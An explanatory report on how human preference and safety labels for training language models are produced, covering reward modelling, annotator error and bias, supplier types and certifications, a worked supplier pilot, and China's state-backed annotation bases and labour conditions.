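# Standards for Data Annotation Work and the Reliability of Human Feedback Data

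## How human judgements become training data

Data annotation is the work of attaching judgements to examples so that developers can train a machine-learning system on them. For the large language models behind chatbots, the examples are mostly pieces of text, and a typical judgement is that one answer is better than another or that a reply is harmful. Annotators (also called raters, labellers or data workers) are paid to make these judgements and follow written guidelines. They often work through a supplier, which is a company or platform that recruits and manages them for an AI developer.

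Pre-training, the first stage of training a language model, only teaches it to predict which words are likely to come next. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that such a model tends to reproduce the patterns in its training text, including harmful and biased speech. Developers therefore need human judgements for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model towards outputs that people have judged better. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open question. But people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, and Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, treats this as a core reason why RLHF works.

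Labelling is a job, with wages, hours, instructions and supervisors. Before a developer can trust the labels it pays for, it needs to know which features of that job change them, by how much, and how to detect those changes.

### From one comparison to a trained model

In an invented example, a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet. The advice in response A is to blot the stain and dab it with cold water and a little wool detergent. Response B is twice as long, neatly laid out and confidently worded, but its advice is to use bleach, which ruins wool.

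An annotator reads both responses and records which is better. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) describes how the chipmaker NVIDIA collected about 40,000 such records. Annotators rated each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and justified the choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web but not consult an AI model. Three to five people labelled each pair independently.

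Suppose four annotators give the carpet question −3, −2, −2 and +1, the last because that annotator liked B's layout. NVIDIA kept the three scores that agreed most, so the +1 is dropped. The other three average −2.33, which rounds to −2, meaning A is better. Dropping the outlier removes a mistake here, but it would also remove a correct score if the other three annotators were wrong. NVIDIA discarded the whole item if the three closest scores differed by more than two points or if any annotator marked neither response as valid.

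The result is a preference label, a record that people judged one response better than another. Lambert explains that developers commonly reduce graded choices to a binary signal, with one response "chosen" and the other "rejected". The chosen response may still be wrong, but less wrong than the rejected one.

Next, the developer trains a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The usual bridge between those numbers and the annotators' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 that Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a companion course, describes as the backbone of reward modelling. In words, the probability that people prefer A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores. In symbols, writing r(A) and r(B) for the scores:

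P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d = r(A) − r(B)

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference d is 1 and the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. The formula predicts that 73 annotators in 100 would choose A. A difference of zero gives 50 in 100, and a difference of three gives about 95. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices more probable under the formula, with bigger adjustments for less probable choices. When the predicted probability of A is 0.73, a mistaken click on B therefore moves the scores more than a correct click on A does.

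Lambert points out that this one number reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone and length, as well as the annotator's culture and the on-screen interface.

In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. No annotator needs to look at these answers. The scores will be higher for whatever the annotators mostly favoured in their earlier choices, whether that was sound advice or length and tidy layout.

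Some developers skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same curve but computes the difference from the language model itself. In the version that Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, set out,

d = β × [log(p(A)/p₀(A)) − log(p(B)/p₀(B))]

Here p is the probability that the model in training assigns to a response, p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and β is a constant that controls how far the model may drift from that copy. The training no longer uses a reward model, but it still uses the same preference labels.

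### Four kinds of label

Preference labels are the main concern in RLHF, but annotators also produce safety labels, which record that a prompt or response is harmful or harmless, or that a response handles a risky prompt properly. If response B had suggested mixing the bleach with ammonia, which gives off poisonous gas, it would have needed a safety label as well. Developers use these labels to train filters like Llama Guard, which flags unsafe conversations, and to build safety tests. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) counts these filters and tests among the safety tools that rely on human judgement, along with red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into behaving badly.

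For a written demonstration, the annotator writes the ideal answer instead of judging one. Developers use demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage in which the model is trained to imitate them. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, the model learns the question-and-answer format at this stage. Demonstrations remain useful for a reasonably long time, but preference labels become outdated because they work best when the responses come from the model being trained or a close relative. Lambert says that buyers of preference labels therefore need the model, the training software and the annotators to be ready in the same few weeks.

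To make a rubric, an expert lists the criteria for a good answer and assigns points to each, and a person or an AI model then scores responses against them. Developers use the scores to compare models and, increasingly, as rewards in training. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice between rubrics and comparisons matters. An AI model wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, and practising lawyers made about 1,500 judgements of each type. Comparisons recovered the intended order far better, with a mean rank correlation of 0.91 against 0.15 for the rubrics (1 is a perfect match), and took less than half the time. The intended order was only what the prompts were designed to produce, which may not match the answers' true quality, and other rubrics might do better. Still, both methods used the same tasks and lawyers from the same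 pool, so the large difference in results came from the form of the question.

### Who stands between the developer and the annotator

The developer and the supplier first agree on a contract and a set of instructions, which outsiders normally don't see. Lambert gives the example of a fairly small contract, worth about $500,000 over six weeks, with labels arriving in weekly batches. The buyer expects to discard more of the early batches, while both sides are still working out what they want. NVIDIA used two suppliers for HelpSteer3-Preference. Scale AI managed the annotators for general, scientific and coding questions, and Translated managed those for other languages. Together they managed more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions.

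Within a project, team leads hand out tasks and pass on instructions, reviewers check finished work, and an arbitrator, usually someone more senior, settles items on which annotators disagree. Annotators differ greatly in how much they know about the purpose of their work. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a long report on a Chinese news site, follows a woman given the pseudonym Katya who took a job with the supplier Mercor. She joined several hundred people on a messaging channel who were writing prompts, ideal answers and detailed criteria. Each task took hours and then went to reviewers. Managers referred to the developer only as "the client", and nobody told her whose model she was helping to train or what the project was for.

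Six computer-science graduate students labelled *OSReward* (2026), a test set for reward models that grade computer-operating AI agents, after trying out the software themselves. Three of them independently judged each item and wrote down their reasons, and three experienced researchers settled disagreements. The written reasons discouraged snap judgements and gave the researchers explanations to compare. The process took about 800 hours of human work, and the same level of care would be hard to sustain for a million labels.

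The company that supplies annotators may influence the labels they give. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the labels from Scale AI's annotators cluster around "better" in one direction or the other, while those from Translated's annotators cluster around the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, explicitly or implicitly, to give firmer judgements. They also suggest that the responses to the multilingual prompts may have been closer in quality, because those prompts came from an older and probably easier collection. The coding prompts came from the same collection and still drew firm judgements, so the age of the prompts cannot fully explain the difference. But coding is a different sort of task, and the two suppliers never labelled the same items, so the cause remains uncertain.

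### Reliability, validity and two kinds of error

Reliability is how consistently an item gets the same label when the same annotator or a different one judges it again. Validity is how well the label measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy is reliable but not valid.

Errors in human labels can be random, with no consistent direction, or systematic, leaning one way. Suppose a response deserves 60 points out of 100, and every annotator's score is off by ten points, with a coin toss deciding whether it is too high or too low. A single label is then unreliable, since it is either 50 or 70. The average of 100 labels is much more reliable, because the typical error shrinks by a factor of the square root of 100, from ten points to one.

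Suppose the annotators also favor longer responses, and this adds three points to every score they give a long response that deserves 60. Its average will settle near 63, so it will beat a shorter response that deserves 62. Collecting more labels would only make this wrong result look more certain.

Using more annotators per item reduces random error, but correcting systematic error requires changing whatever causes the bias, which might be the guidelines, the pay scheme or the mix of annotators. Someone has to notice the bias first, and agreement between annotators will not reveal it, because people who share a bias agree with one another. Yang and colleagues make this point about both rubrics and comparisons, noting that raters can converge on surface cues that are only loosely connected with quality.

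Banerjee and colleagues had an AI judge vote 32 times on each pair of responses, and on helpfulness questions about 92% of its votes matched its own majority verdict. They caution that such consistency does not show that a judge reflects human preferences, so they compared a separate AI judge, the one that scored their final results, with two of the paper's authors on 50 comparisons per task. It agreed with each of them roughly as often as they agreed with each other. On summaries, however, the two humans agreed only 60% of the time, which is a low standard because coin-flipping would have given about 50%. Researchers therefore also report statistics such as Cohen's kappa, which correct for agreement by chance.

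### Where human labels still enter in 2026

In 2022 the standard post-training recipe was demonstrations, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces how it has changed since. Large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks became central in 2025, and by 2026 some developers were training many specialist models and merging them into one. Much of this needs no annotator, because a computer can check whether a program runs or a sum is correct. For less clear-cut tasks, developers use AI feedback, in which a language model judges the output. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes methods that use a list of principles written by people, or rubrics written by people or models.

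Price is a strong argument for switching to synthetic data. Banerjee and colleagues estimated that a human preference example costs about $1.30 and a synthetic one costs one to two cents, then trained three small open models on as much of each kind as a fixed budget would buy. A few hundred dollars of synthetic data produced most of the available improvement. On helpfulness, human data overtook synthetic data for two of the three models, but only at $13,000. On summaries, human data never caught up. I don't think this means the end of human labelling, though.

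The price of human labels is an estimate based on a single project from 2022. An AI judge decided which answers won, so any bias AI judges share would make the synthetic data look better than it is. One widely used human dataset did clearly worse than another, even after the usual cleaning, which suggests that how people produce the labels matters as well as who or what produces them.

Developers still buy human feedback. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) states that it "continues to play a central role" in this phase of training, alongside synthetic data. Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 5, the technical report released with the model in July 2026, that it engages workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It repeated the statement for its later model Claude Fable 5.1. According to a report in The Information, relayed by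 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models.

Demand has grown for professionals who can judge work that no program can check. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters are advertising that rate for attorneys. Older, cheaper labels are also still used. NVIDIA began collecting HelpSteer3-Preference around August 2024. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) used it to train a reward model, together with public votes from the Arena website and synthetic safety data, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used the same data again. Labels that an annotator made in a hurry can therefore affect several models over a number of years.

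Very little of this material is public. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and names NVIDIA's HelpSteer series as the largest recent release. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the model's training material but does not give the number of labels or describe the annotators or their guidelines. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* cites a review of major RLHF papers, most of which gave no figures on agreement between annotators in their methodology sections. So for most commercial models, an outsider cannot compare labels made under different working conditions. Such comparisons have to come from the few open datasets, or from experiments in which researchers hire the annotators themselves.

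## Choosing a supplier of labels and what its certificates prove

A developer that needs labels first has to decide whether to use its own staff, hire an outsourcing firm that manages teams of annotators, post the work on an open crowd platform, or go to a marketplace that recruits experts.

A developer has the most control when its own staff do the labelling, because an annotator who is unsure of a rule can ask the person who wrote it. The drawback is that staff can label only a limited amount of data. Kohlenberg, Horns and colleagues (2024) labelled product reviews themselves for *Learning to Predict Usage Options of Product Reviews with LLM-Generated Labels*. They found the work mentally straining and labelled about 100 reviews an hour.

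A managed firm can supply far more people. Sama has over 3,000 workers in Kenya and about 300 in Uganda, according to Fairwork (2025), a research project that rates employers. Such a firm typically gives the buyer a single contact and employs annotators directly, in a shared office and in small teams under an experienced reviewer. A stable team can learn from its mistakes, and unreleased model responses are easier to keep secret in an office than in thousands of homes.

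On an open crowd platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) or Prolific, people sign up and pick small tasks from a list. A buyer can quickly collect judgements from a broad mix of people, which suits questions like whether the public would find a joke offensive. But the buyer has to screen and train the workers and check their work.

Expert marketplaces recruit people with professional credentials. *Humans in the machine* (2026), a report by the Turkish news outlet Bianet, names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1, and says pay can exceed $150 an hour. Hiring these experts can be worth the money when only a lawyer would spot the mistake, but it is needlessly expensive for judging whether a reply is polite.

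### How platforms and firms compare

Psychologists have compared the crowd platforms they use to recruit survey participants. Peer, Rothschild and colleagues (2021), in *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research*, ran two studies with about 4,000 participants in total from MTurk, Prolific, CloudResearch and two survey panels. The sources differed considerably, especially in participants' attention, honesty and understanding of the instructions. In *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (2023), participants from Prolific and CloudResearch were more likely to pass attention checks than those from MTurk, the survey company Qualtrics or an undergraduate pool.

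These results cover only part of what a labelling project needs, because an attentive participant can still misjudge a legal argument. The results also depend on which filters the researchers turn on. CloudResearch objected to a comparison run by its rival Prolific and proposed a new one, with 500 respondents from each platform and CloudResearch's own quality filters turned on. The objection is reasonable, though both companies have an interest in the outcome.

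Screening can make platforms look much more alike. *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) ran the same video-rating test five times each on MTurk and Prolific, with new participants every time and similar entry requirements. The two platforms gave similarly reproducible results, and their average scores for individual clips had a correlation of 0.94. However, Prolific's participants marked down frozen frames more heavily.

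*Quality Assured* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2024), the largest test of managed firms, compared four annotation companies with MTurk workers. Both groups traced surgical instruments in the same video frames, producing 57,648 outlines. The MTurk workers had to have completed more than 5,000 tasks, with 98% of them accepted, which is a stricter requirement than usual. About 20% of their images were still spam, meaning deliberately careless work done to collect the payment, while the companies delivered none. With spam excluded, the share of images without a severe error, such as a missed instrument, was more than twice as high for every company as for MTurk. The companies' work cost 24.5% to 81.5% as much as MTurk's.

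Managed firms did much worse in the study by Kohlenberg and colleagues. The researchers' own team and two commercial vendors each read the same 2,000 customer reviews and wrote down what the products can be used for. The researchers then trained identical small models on each set of labels and tested them on 2,000 other reviews. The model trained on the team's labels scored 0.598 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.296 for Vendor A and 0.179 for Vendor B. A model trained on labels from GPT-4 did as well as the one trained on the team's labels.

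Both vendors tended to miss uses. The researchers found a use in about 30% of the reviews, Vendor A in 24% and Vendor B in 18%, and the models trained on the vendors' labels also predicted too few uses. The researchers' own labels had an advantage because the researchers wrote the test answers too. But the same test applied to both vendors, so this doesn't readily explain why Vendor A did better than Vendor B.

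These results are compatible, because Rädsch and colleagues compared firms with a crowd, while Kohlenberg and colleagues compared firms with the people who had defined the task. The tasks also differ, since annotators can see an instrument's outline on the screen but have to learn a definition before deciding what counts as a use. In that respect the review task is closer to preference labelling, although neither study collected preference labels.

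### Crowd workers and experts

Whether experts are worth the extra money depends partly on the kind of mistakes crowd workers make. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), German speakers recruited through Prolific labelled TikTok material for hate speech, and an expert relabelled 120 items without seeing their answers. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority label on 88.3% of these items, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The expert's average kappa with individual workers was 0.65, while the workers' average with one another was 0.47. This pattern is expected when individual mistakes are largely random, and a majority vote removes many such mistakes.

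A crowd can also share a bias. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd workers and experts rated how empathetic replies were. The crowd gave higher ratings, and its agreement with the experts, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.1 to 0.63 with a median of 0.33. The researchers suggest that untrained raters may judge the intention they perceive instead of what the reply expresses.

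Two other studies found weak crowd labels. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), which examines errors in existing datasets, reports agreement (kappa) of 0.07 among MTurk workers and 0.85 among experts. The experts had reconciled their differences first, so the gap overstates how much better they were when working alone. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 US crowd workers labelled texts chosen to include easy and difficult cases. They agreed with the study's human coders less than language models did. An AI model is therefore a serious alternative for a buyer considering an unscreened crowd.

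A fair comparison for RLHF would have both groups judge the same pairs of responses, as in the MultiPref dataset. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two people with a relevant graduate degree and two ordinary crowd workers labelled each of the dataset's 10,461 comparisons. *ResponseRank* used one label per comparison for training, drawn at random from the four, so its results do not show whether the experts' labels produce a better model.

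### What each certificate covers

A buyer that has no such measurements for a supplier may look at the supplier's certificates instead. The table groups the common certification schemes by subject.

| Scheme | Subject | Who inspects | What they inspect | Do they test label accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001 | Process | An independent certification firm | How the company manages quality, trains staff and corrects faults | No |
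| ISO/IEC 42001 | Process | An independent certification firm | How the company manages AI systems and their risks | No |
| ISO/IEC 5259-4 | Process | No outside inspector is built in | How an organisation plans, labels and checks data | Only if the organisation does so itself |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Security | An independent certification firm | How the company manages information security | No |
| SOC 2 | Security | An independent accountant | Controls over security and, optionally, privacy and other matters | No |
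| B Corp | Labour and wider social impact | Assessors for the non-profit B Lab | Treatment of workers, governance and environmental impact | No |
| Fairwork | Labour | Academic researchers | Pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation | No |
| Partnership on AI | Labour | Nobody; the buyer applies the guidance | Pay, pilots, choice of workers, instructions and communication | No, but it tells buyers to run a pilot |

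None of these schemes belongs to a fourth group that would certify output by having an outsider check a sample of labels against correct answers. China has its own labelling standard and skill certificates.

ISO 9001 is the closest to what many buyers want, because it deals with quality. The auditor checks that the supplier has worked out what the customer requires, inspects its own work and deals with faults. If the contract contains no accuracy requirement, a supplier can pass the audit without measuring the accuracy of its labels. ISO/IEC 42001 includes controls on the quality and origin of data, but the auditor again examines how the company manages data rather than the data itself.

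A SOC 2 report can cover "processing integrity", which concerns whether a system handles data completely and accurately. A system that stores and delivers an annotator's wrong choice unchanged has still processed it accurately, so processing integrity doesn't imply that the labels are correct.

The ISO/IEC 5259 series deals directly with machine learning data. Part 4, *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), has a clause on labelling, with headings for specifications, roles, tools, assigning tasks, checking results and revising them. Its principles include protecting annotators' health and well-being, and validating data by measuring it against specified targets. But the series defines data quality as meeting the organisation's own requirements in a specified context, so a supplier with a low target could follow the process and still deliver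 poor labels.

Part 4 of ISO/IEC 5259 is also guidance, and TrustThink's catalogue of AI standards lists it as not certifiable. The management requirements are in Part 3. A buyer who sees "ISO/IEC 5259" in a brochure should therefore ask which part it refers to, who checked compliance and what accuracy target the supplier set.

Fairwork goes furthest in checking a company's claims about its workers. Its researchers read public documents, question managers and interview workers confidentially for about an hour each. External reviewers then score the evidence independently. Fairwork's (2025) report on the supplier Appen sets out the full scoring scheme, which covers five principles and has ten thresholds worth one point each. None of the thresholds involves examining labels. Fairwork's newest supplier assessment, *AI Supply Chain Evaluation* (2026), applies the same principles to Tinkogroup,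 an Estonian company whose remote workers are mostly in Ukraine.

Sama's record shows how much a rating depends on the inspection. Sama is a certified B Corp, yet it initially earned no Fairwork points in 2023. After promising 24 changes, it ended that year with 5 out of 10. Two years later, Fairwork could not confirm seven of those changes and gave it 3 out of 10. Sama had refused access to its sites, so the researchers found 32 workers through unions, other contacts and a public call. Fairwork cautions that a missing point does not prove bad practice, since it can result from missing evidence. Still, the B Corp certification was a poor guide to how Sama would score on Fairwork's labour standards, and it is an even less direct guide to label accuracy.

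### From a sound process to a sound label

The best argument for certificates is practical. If a supplier keeps proper records, a buyer who finds a bad batch can trace it to the annotators, the reviewer and the version of the guidelines used. Training records show who learned the task and when. Better working conditions may also reduce turnover and so keep more experienced people on the project. Fairwork argues that fair pay and job security help companies keep skilled data workers. In its *Data Enrichment Sourcing Guidelines* (2022), Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, researchers and civil-society groups, recommends a consistent workforce for complex data enrichment tasks (annotation and similar work) because it can improve data quality.

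This argument holds only if the certificate reflects real working conditions, those conditions keep people in the job, and experience improves their labels. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* provides some evidence for the last condition, finding that MTurk workers who had done more of the task produced better labels. However, the workers who stayed longer may have been more careful from the start, so experience may not explain the difference.

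There is stronger evidence that a respectable process can achieve very little. All four companies in the surgical study had reviewers who could correct every image before delivery, the kind of step that quality auditors favor. Rädsch and colleagues obtained the work from before and after this review and found that, with the fuller instructions, median accuracy did not change at two companies and rose by less than 2% at the other two. Most severe errors remained. Paying more did not improve the review either, but clearer instructions with pictures substantially improved the outlines.

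The researchers had also checked that all four companies met guidelines on working conditions. Because no company with poor conditions took part, the study cannot show whether good conditions improved the labels. None of the supplier comparisons above groups suppliers by certificate. Certification under some schemes plausibly indicates reliable labels, but this evidence does not show whether it does.

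Certificates are still useful for what they cover. A developer sending out responses from an unreleased model has good reason to insist on ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2, and one that cares about annotators' working conditions should read the Fairwork report. For label quality, a certificate is at most a reason to shortlist a supplier.

### What developers ask of suppliers

Developers' public requirements mostly concern the treatment of workers. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic states that it works only with platforms that share its belief in fair and ethical pay and commit to safe workplaces in every location. The platforms must also follow Anthropic's wellness standards for crowd workers, which are part of its procurement contracts. The passage contains nothing about accuracy, qualifications or agreement between annotators, though the unpublished contracts may cover these.

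Partnership on AI worked with Google DeepMind on its sourcing resources, which Google DeepMind has put into practice. Under the five guidelines, developers should pay workers above the local living wage, run a pilot, match workers to the task, test the instructions on them, and give them a way to ask questions.

Partnership on AI's *Data Enrichment Vendor Engagement Guidance* (2024), a draft for public comment, turns these into questions for a supplier. A buyer would learn more about the labels from the answers to several of them than from a certificate. These questions cover how the supplier checks that annotators have understood a task, how often it checks again, and whether a small group can try the task first. They also cover how many annotators left in the past 12 months, and how many of those resigned rather than lost their jobs over performance. The supplier provides the answers itself,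 so a buyer should still check the labels directly.

### A pilot with 300 items

Suppose a developer has to choose between two suppliers, X and Y. It randomly selects 300 pairs of responses to the prompts it needs labelled and sends them to both suppliers with the same guidelines, software and deadlines. If one supplier asks a question, both get the answer. For each pair, three annotators at each supplier independently choose the better response, with no ties allowed, and the majority choice becomes that supplier's label.

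That makes 900 labels per supplier. Thirty annotators should share them, because a pilot with only three people would mostly measure those three. Real projects spread the work widely. According to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), about 1,000 people recruited through Scale AI labelled the HelpSteer2 dataset, at roughly 75 examples each. The contract should also require that the pilot's annotators come from the team that will do the main job, because a supplier that knows it is being tested may assign its best people. Rädsch and colleagues hid their experiment among ordinary projects to avoid such effects.

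Before any labels arrive, two of the developer's experts independently label 100 of the 300 pairs, chosen at random, and settle their differences. The suppliers don't know which 100. Imagine these results:

| | Y matches the experts | Y does not |
|---|---|---|
| X matches the experts | 70 | 14 |
| X does not | 6 | 10 |

X is right on 84 items and Y on 76. For a single supplier, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share correct and n is the number of items. That gives 84% plus or minus 7 points for X and 76% plus or minus 8 points for Y.

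Comparing the suppliers needs a different calculation, because both labelled the same items. When they agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so only the 20 disagreements affect the gap. With b for the items only X got right and c for the items only Y got right, the margin is

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = 1.96 × √(20 − 0.64) / 100 = 0.086

X leads by 8 points, plus or minus 8.6, so the true gap could plausibly be anything from about 17 points in X's favour to slightly under one point in Y's. A buyer who chose X on this evidence would probably be right, but the pilot does not rule out that Y is better.

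More annotators per item would not narrow this margin much, since it depends mainly on how many items have an expert answer. Labelling the other 200 would be slow, but the experts only need to label those where X and Y disagree. Say there are 40, and the experts, without knowing which supplier chose what, side with X on 28 and with Y on 12. Over all 300 items, X wins 42 disagreements and Y wins 18. The lead is still 8 points, but the margin falls to 5, so X is ahead. The developer should plan this second step from the start, because adding it only after a disappointing result makes a false winner more likely.

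The experts' own consistency matters too. If the two experts agreed on only 80 of the first 100 items and settled each disagreement in favour of one of them, their scores against the final answers would average 90. X's score of 84 looks better compared with that average than with a perfect 100.

Finally, the developer should read the mistakes. Suppose 19 of Y's 24 errors on the hidden items favour the longer response, while X's 16 are evenly split. If the experts preferred long and short responses about equally often, random mistakes would have favoured the longer response about 12 times out of 24. Y's annotators are probably biased towards length. This bias may be easier to correct than X's scattered errors, so before rejecting Y, the developer could add a rule about length to the guidelines and send the same annotators 100 new pairs.

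## China's national annotation bases and its labelling standard

China's government is more involved in data annotation than most governments, which leave developers and suppliers to decide how annotators work and how to check their labels. It supports annotation bases, which are clusters of labelling companies, training and facilities in particular cities, and it backs skill certificates for individual annotators. It has also published a national standard for labelling the data that trains generative AI. Unlike the ISO certificates, this standard sets a failure rate above which a supplier must discard a batch of labels.

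### From seven cities to 39

The government chose seven pilot cities in 2024, including Chengdu, Shenyang, Hefei and Changsha. NPR's *Greetings from Shenyang, China, where workers sort AI data in 'Severance'-like ways* (2025) describes a visit to a data centre in Shenyang, one of the northern cities that, according to the report, used to depend on fading industries such as steelmaking and now hope to attract AI work.

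A national policy followed in December 2024, in opinions from the National Development and Reform Commission (2025), China's economic planning agency, and three other government bodies. Its target is for the labelling industry to grow by more than 20% a year up to 2027. The opinions support tax relief for labelling companies, vouchers for computing power and government purchases of labelling services. They also call for national standards on labelling quality and for certificates that recognise annotators' skills.

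Officials have mostly measured progress by the amount of data labelled and the number of jobs created. According to Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026), the seven cities had labelled more than 119 petabytes by mid-2026 and employed about 140,000 annotators. A petabyte is a million gigabytes, so this is about 850 gigabytes per annotator. Most of it is probably images, video and sensor recordings, because text takes up so little space. If a preference label, with its prompt and two responses, takes 5 kilobytes, 850 gigabytes would hold 170 million of them. The total therefore does not show how many preference labels the bases produce. Nor do Xinhua's figures show how good the labels are, since they do not include accuracy or agreement between annotators.

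A newer plan puts more emphasis on quality. The National Data Administration's *Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), the April draft of a plan that the government issued in June, lists labelling accuracy among the standards for a good dataset but sets no minimum. It also proposes judging datasets partly by how well models perform after training on them, with the results recognised nationwide. Such a test would come much closer to certifying labels than an audit of a supplier's paperwork does.

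The draft also describes an expected shift from routine human work towards experts and automated tools. It gives three ways of dividing the job: a model labels and a person corrects, a person labels and a model checks, or one model labels and another checks, with no annotator involved.

In August 2026 the government announced pilots in 32 more cities. MLex's *China to expand data-labeling pilots to 32 more cities* (2026) puts the new total at 39 and lists manufacturing, healthcare, transport and robotics among the fields they will cover. China Daily's *China launches new data pilots, tests token subscriptions* (2026) adds that the pilots should produce datasets for real-world applications. Neither article mentions chatbot feedback, so neither supports treating the bases as a national RLHF workforce.

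The skill certificates are further along. China recognised "artificial intelligence trainer" as an occupation in 2020, and data labelling is part of the job. In 2025, 16,300 people took the assessments in Shanghai and nearly 11,000 received certificates, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI opens new employment windows* (2026). About a third of the candidates did not get one, so the assessment does screen people, but the Shanghai figures do not show whether it screens out those who would have produced bad labels.

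### Who does the labelling

*Global data empires*, the most detailed research on Chinese annotators, describes the industry just before the national pilots. Wu, Muldoon and Xia studied 11 workplaces between July 2019 and January 2024 and interviewed 192 people, including 102 annotators, team leads and supervisors. Their findings describe the industry the government decided to expand, but conditions in the bases may be different.

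Large technology companies run some inland centres for their own use, each with 50 to 100 annotators. (Wu and colleagues call these "data labelling bases", but they are not the national bases.) Running such a centre often costs more than hiring a supplier. Companies do it mainly for secrecy, since the data a company labels reveals what it plans to develop next.

One of these centres opened in Guizhou province in 2018, in a community for people whom an anti-poverty programme had moved from mountain villages. The local government offered the company three years rent-free and asked it to give priority to disadvantaged women, including those who were middle-aged or divorced or had little education. Annotators at company centres received 1,500 yuan a month (about $209), plus bonuses based on how much work they completed.

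Sixth Tone's *Behind China's AI Boom Are Computer Rooms Full of Rural Workers*, an essay that draws on the same research, describes daily life there. Mothers take their children to school, then hurry to the computer room to compete for the latest tasks, mostly marking up images for self-driving cars. Timers, correction slips and rework orders are part of the routine. The managers know whose eyes are inflamed and who has to leave at 4:30 to collect a child, and they hand out work accordingly. A project manager at one technology company said this worked better than the company's scheduling algorithms and cost much less.

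Orders fluctuated. When they ran short, wages became unstable and people left, so the centre had to recruit and train newcomers before the next peak. Quality then fell and rework increased. Local officials tried to retain workers by paying them 50 yuan a day to attend training sessions, which were really basic labelling drills. It is plausible that unstable work leads to worse labels in this way, and the researchers saw it happen. But the essay gives no error rates from before and after a slump, so the size of the effect is unknown.

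The only accuracy figure in this research comes from a technology company, which told Wu and colleagues that its own centres achieved 97% to 98%, well above most of the outside firms it used. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to close and frequent communication between the company and its centres. That is reasonable, but the company may also have sent different tasks to the outside firms. Neither the paper nor the essay explains which tasks the figure covers or who decided that a label was correct. An accuracy of 97% is also much easier to achieve when drawing boxes around cars than when judging which of two answers is better.

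Independent labelling factories are much larger, with 500 to 1,000 annotators working for several clients. One in Guizhou employed only vocational-school students on internships. *China's AI boom depends on an army of exploited student interns* (Zhou and Chen, 2023) describes similar arrangements elsewhere. A student called Lucy (a pseudonym) earned just over 1,000 yuan a month, about 80% of the local minimum wage, for sorting audio files and telling trees from pedestrians in videos. Her school required the class to complete the internship to graduate.

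Students at a school in Zhejiang received 0.32 to 0.38 yuan for each handwritten maths problem they labelled, and a daily ranking showed who had processed the most. The school ended the programme in 2021 after complaints about low pay and overwork. Since 2022, education ministry rules have required employers to pay interns the minimum wage, and have barred schools from taking a commission or making students do "simple, repetitive work". Ranking students by volume gives them a reason to rush, but Zhou and Chen do not report how accurate the students' labels were.

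Other work passes through small brokerages, typically with around 20 staff, that take orders from large companies and pass them down to cheaper towns. Wu and colleagues found that the large companies agree not to ask who does the labelling. Monthly wages at one subcontractor had dropped to between 1,500 and 3,000 yuan, though a manager recalled rates above 10,000 yuan in 2015 and 2016. A buyer at the top of the chain would struggle to trace a bad batch of labels to the people who made it.

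Language-model feedback requires different recruits. A factory in Chongqing, staffed mostly by recent graduates, chose people for maths projects by their marks in the national exam and preferred language or literature majors for writing dialogue. Each batch of language-model data needed so much rework that piece rates would have badly cut the factory's earnings, so it persuaded the client to fund monthly salaries. Monthly salaries remove one reason for annotators to hurry, but Wu and colleagues did not measure the effect on the labels. Friday Harbor's *East Data, West Computing, and Descending Labor* (2026), a column from a mapping lab at the University of Washington, lists ranking model answers and testing sensitive prompts among the work now moving to smaller cities.

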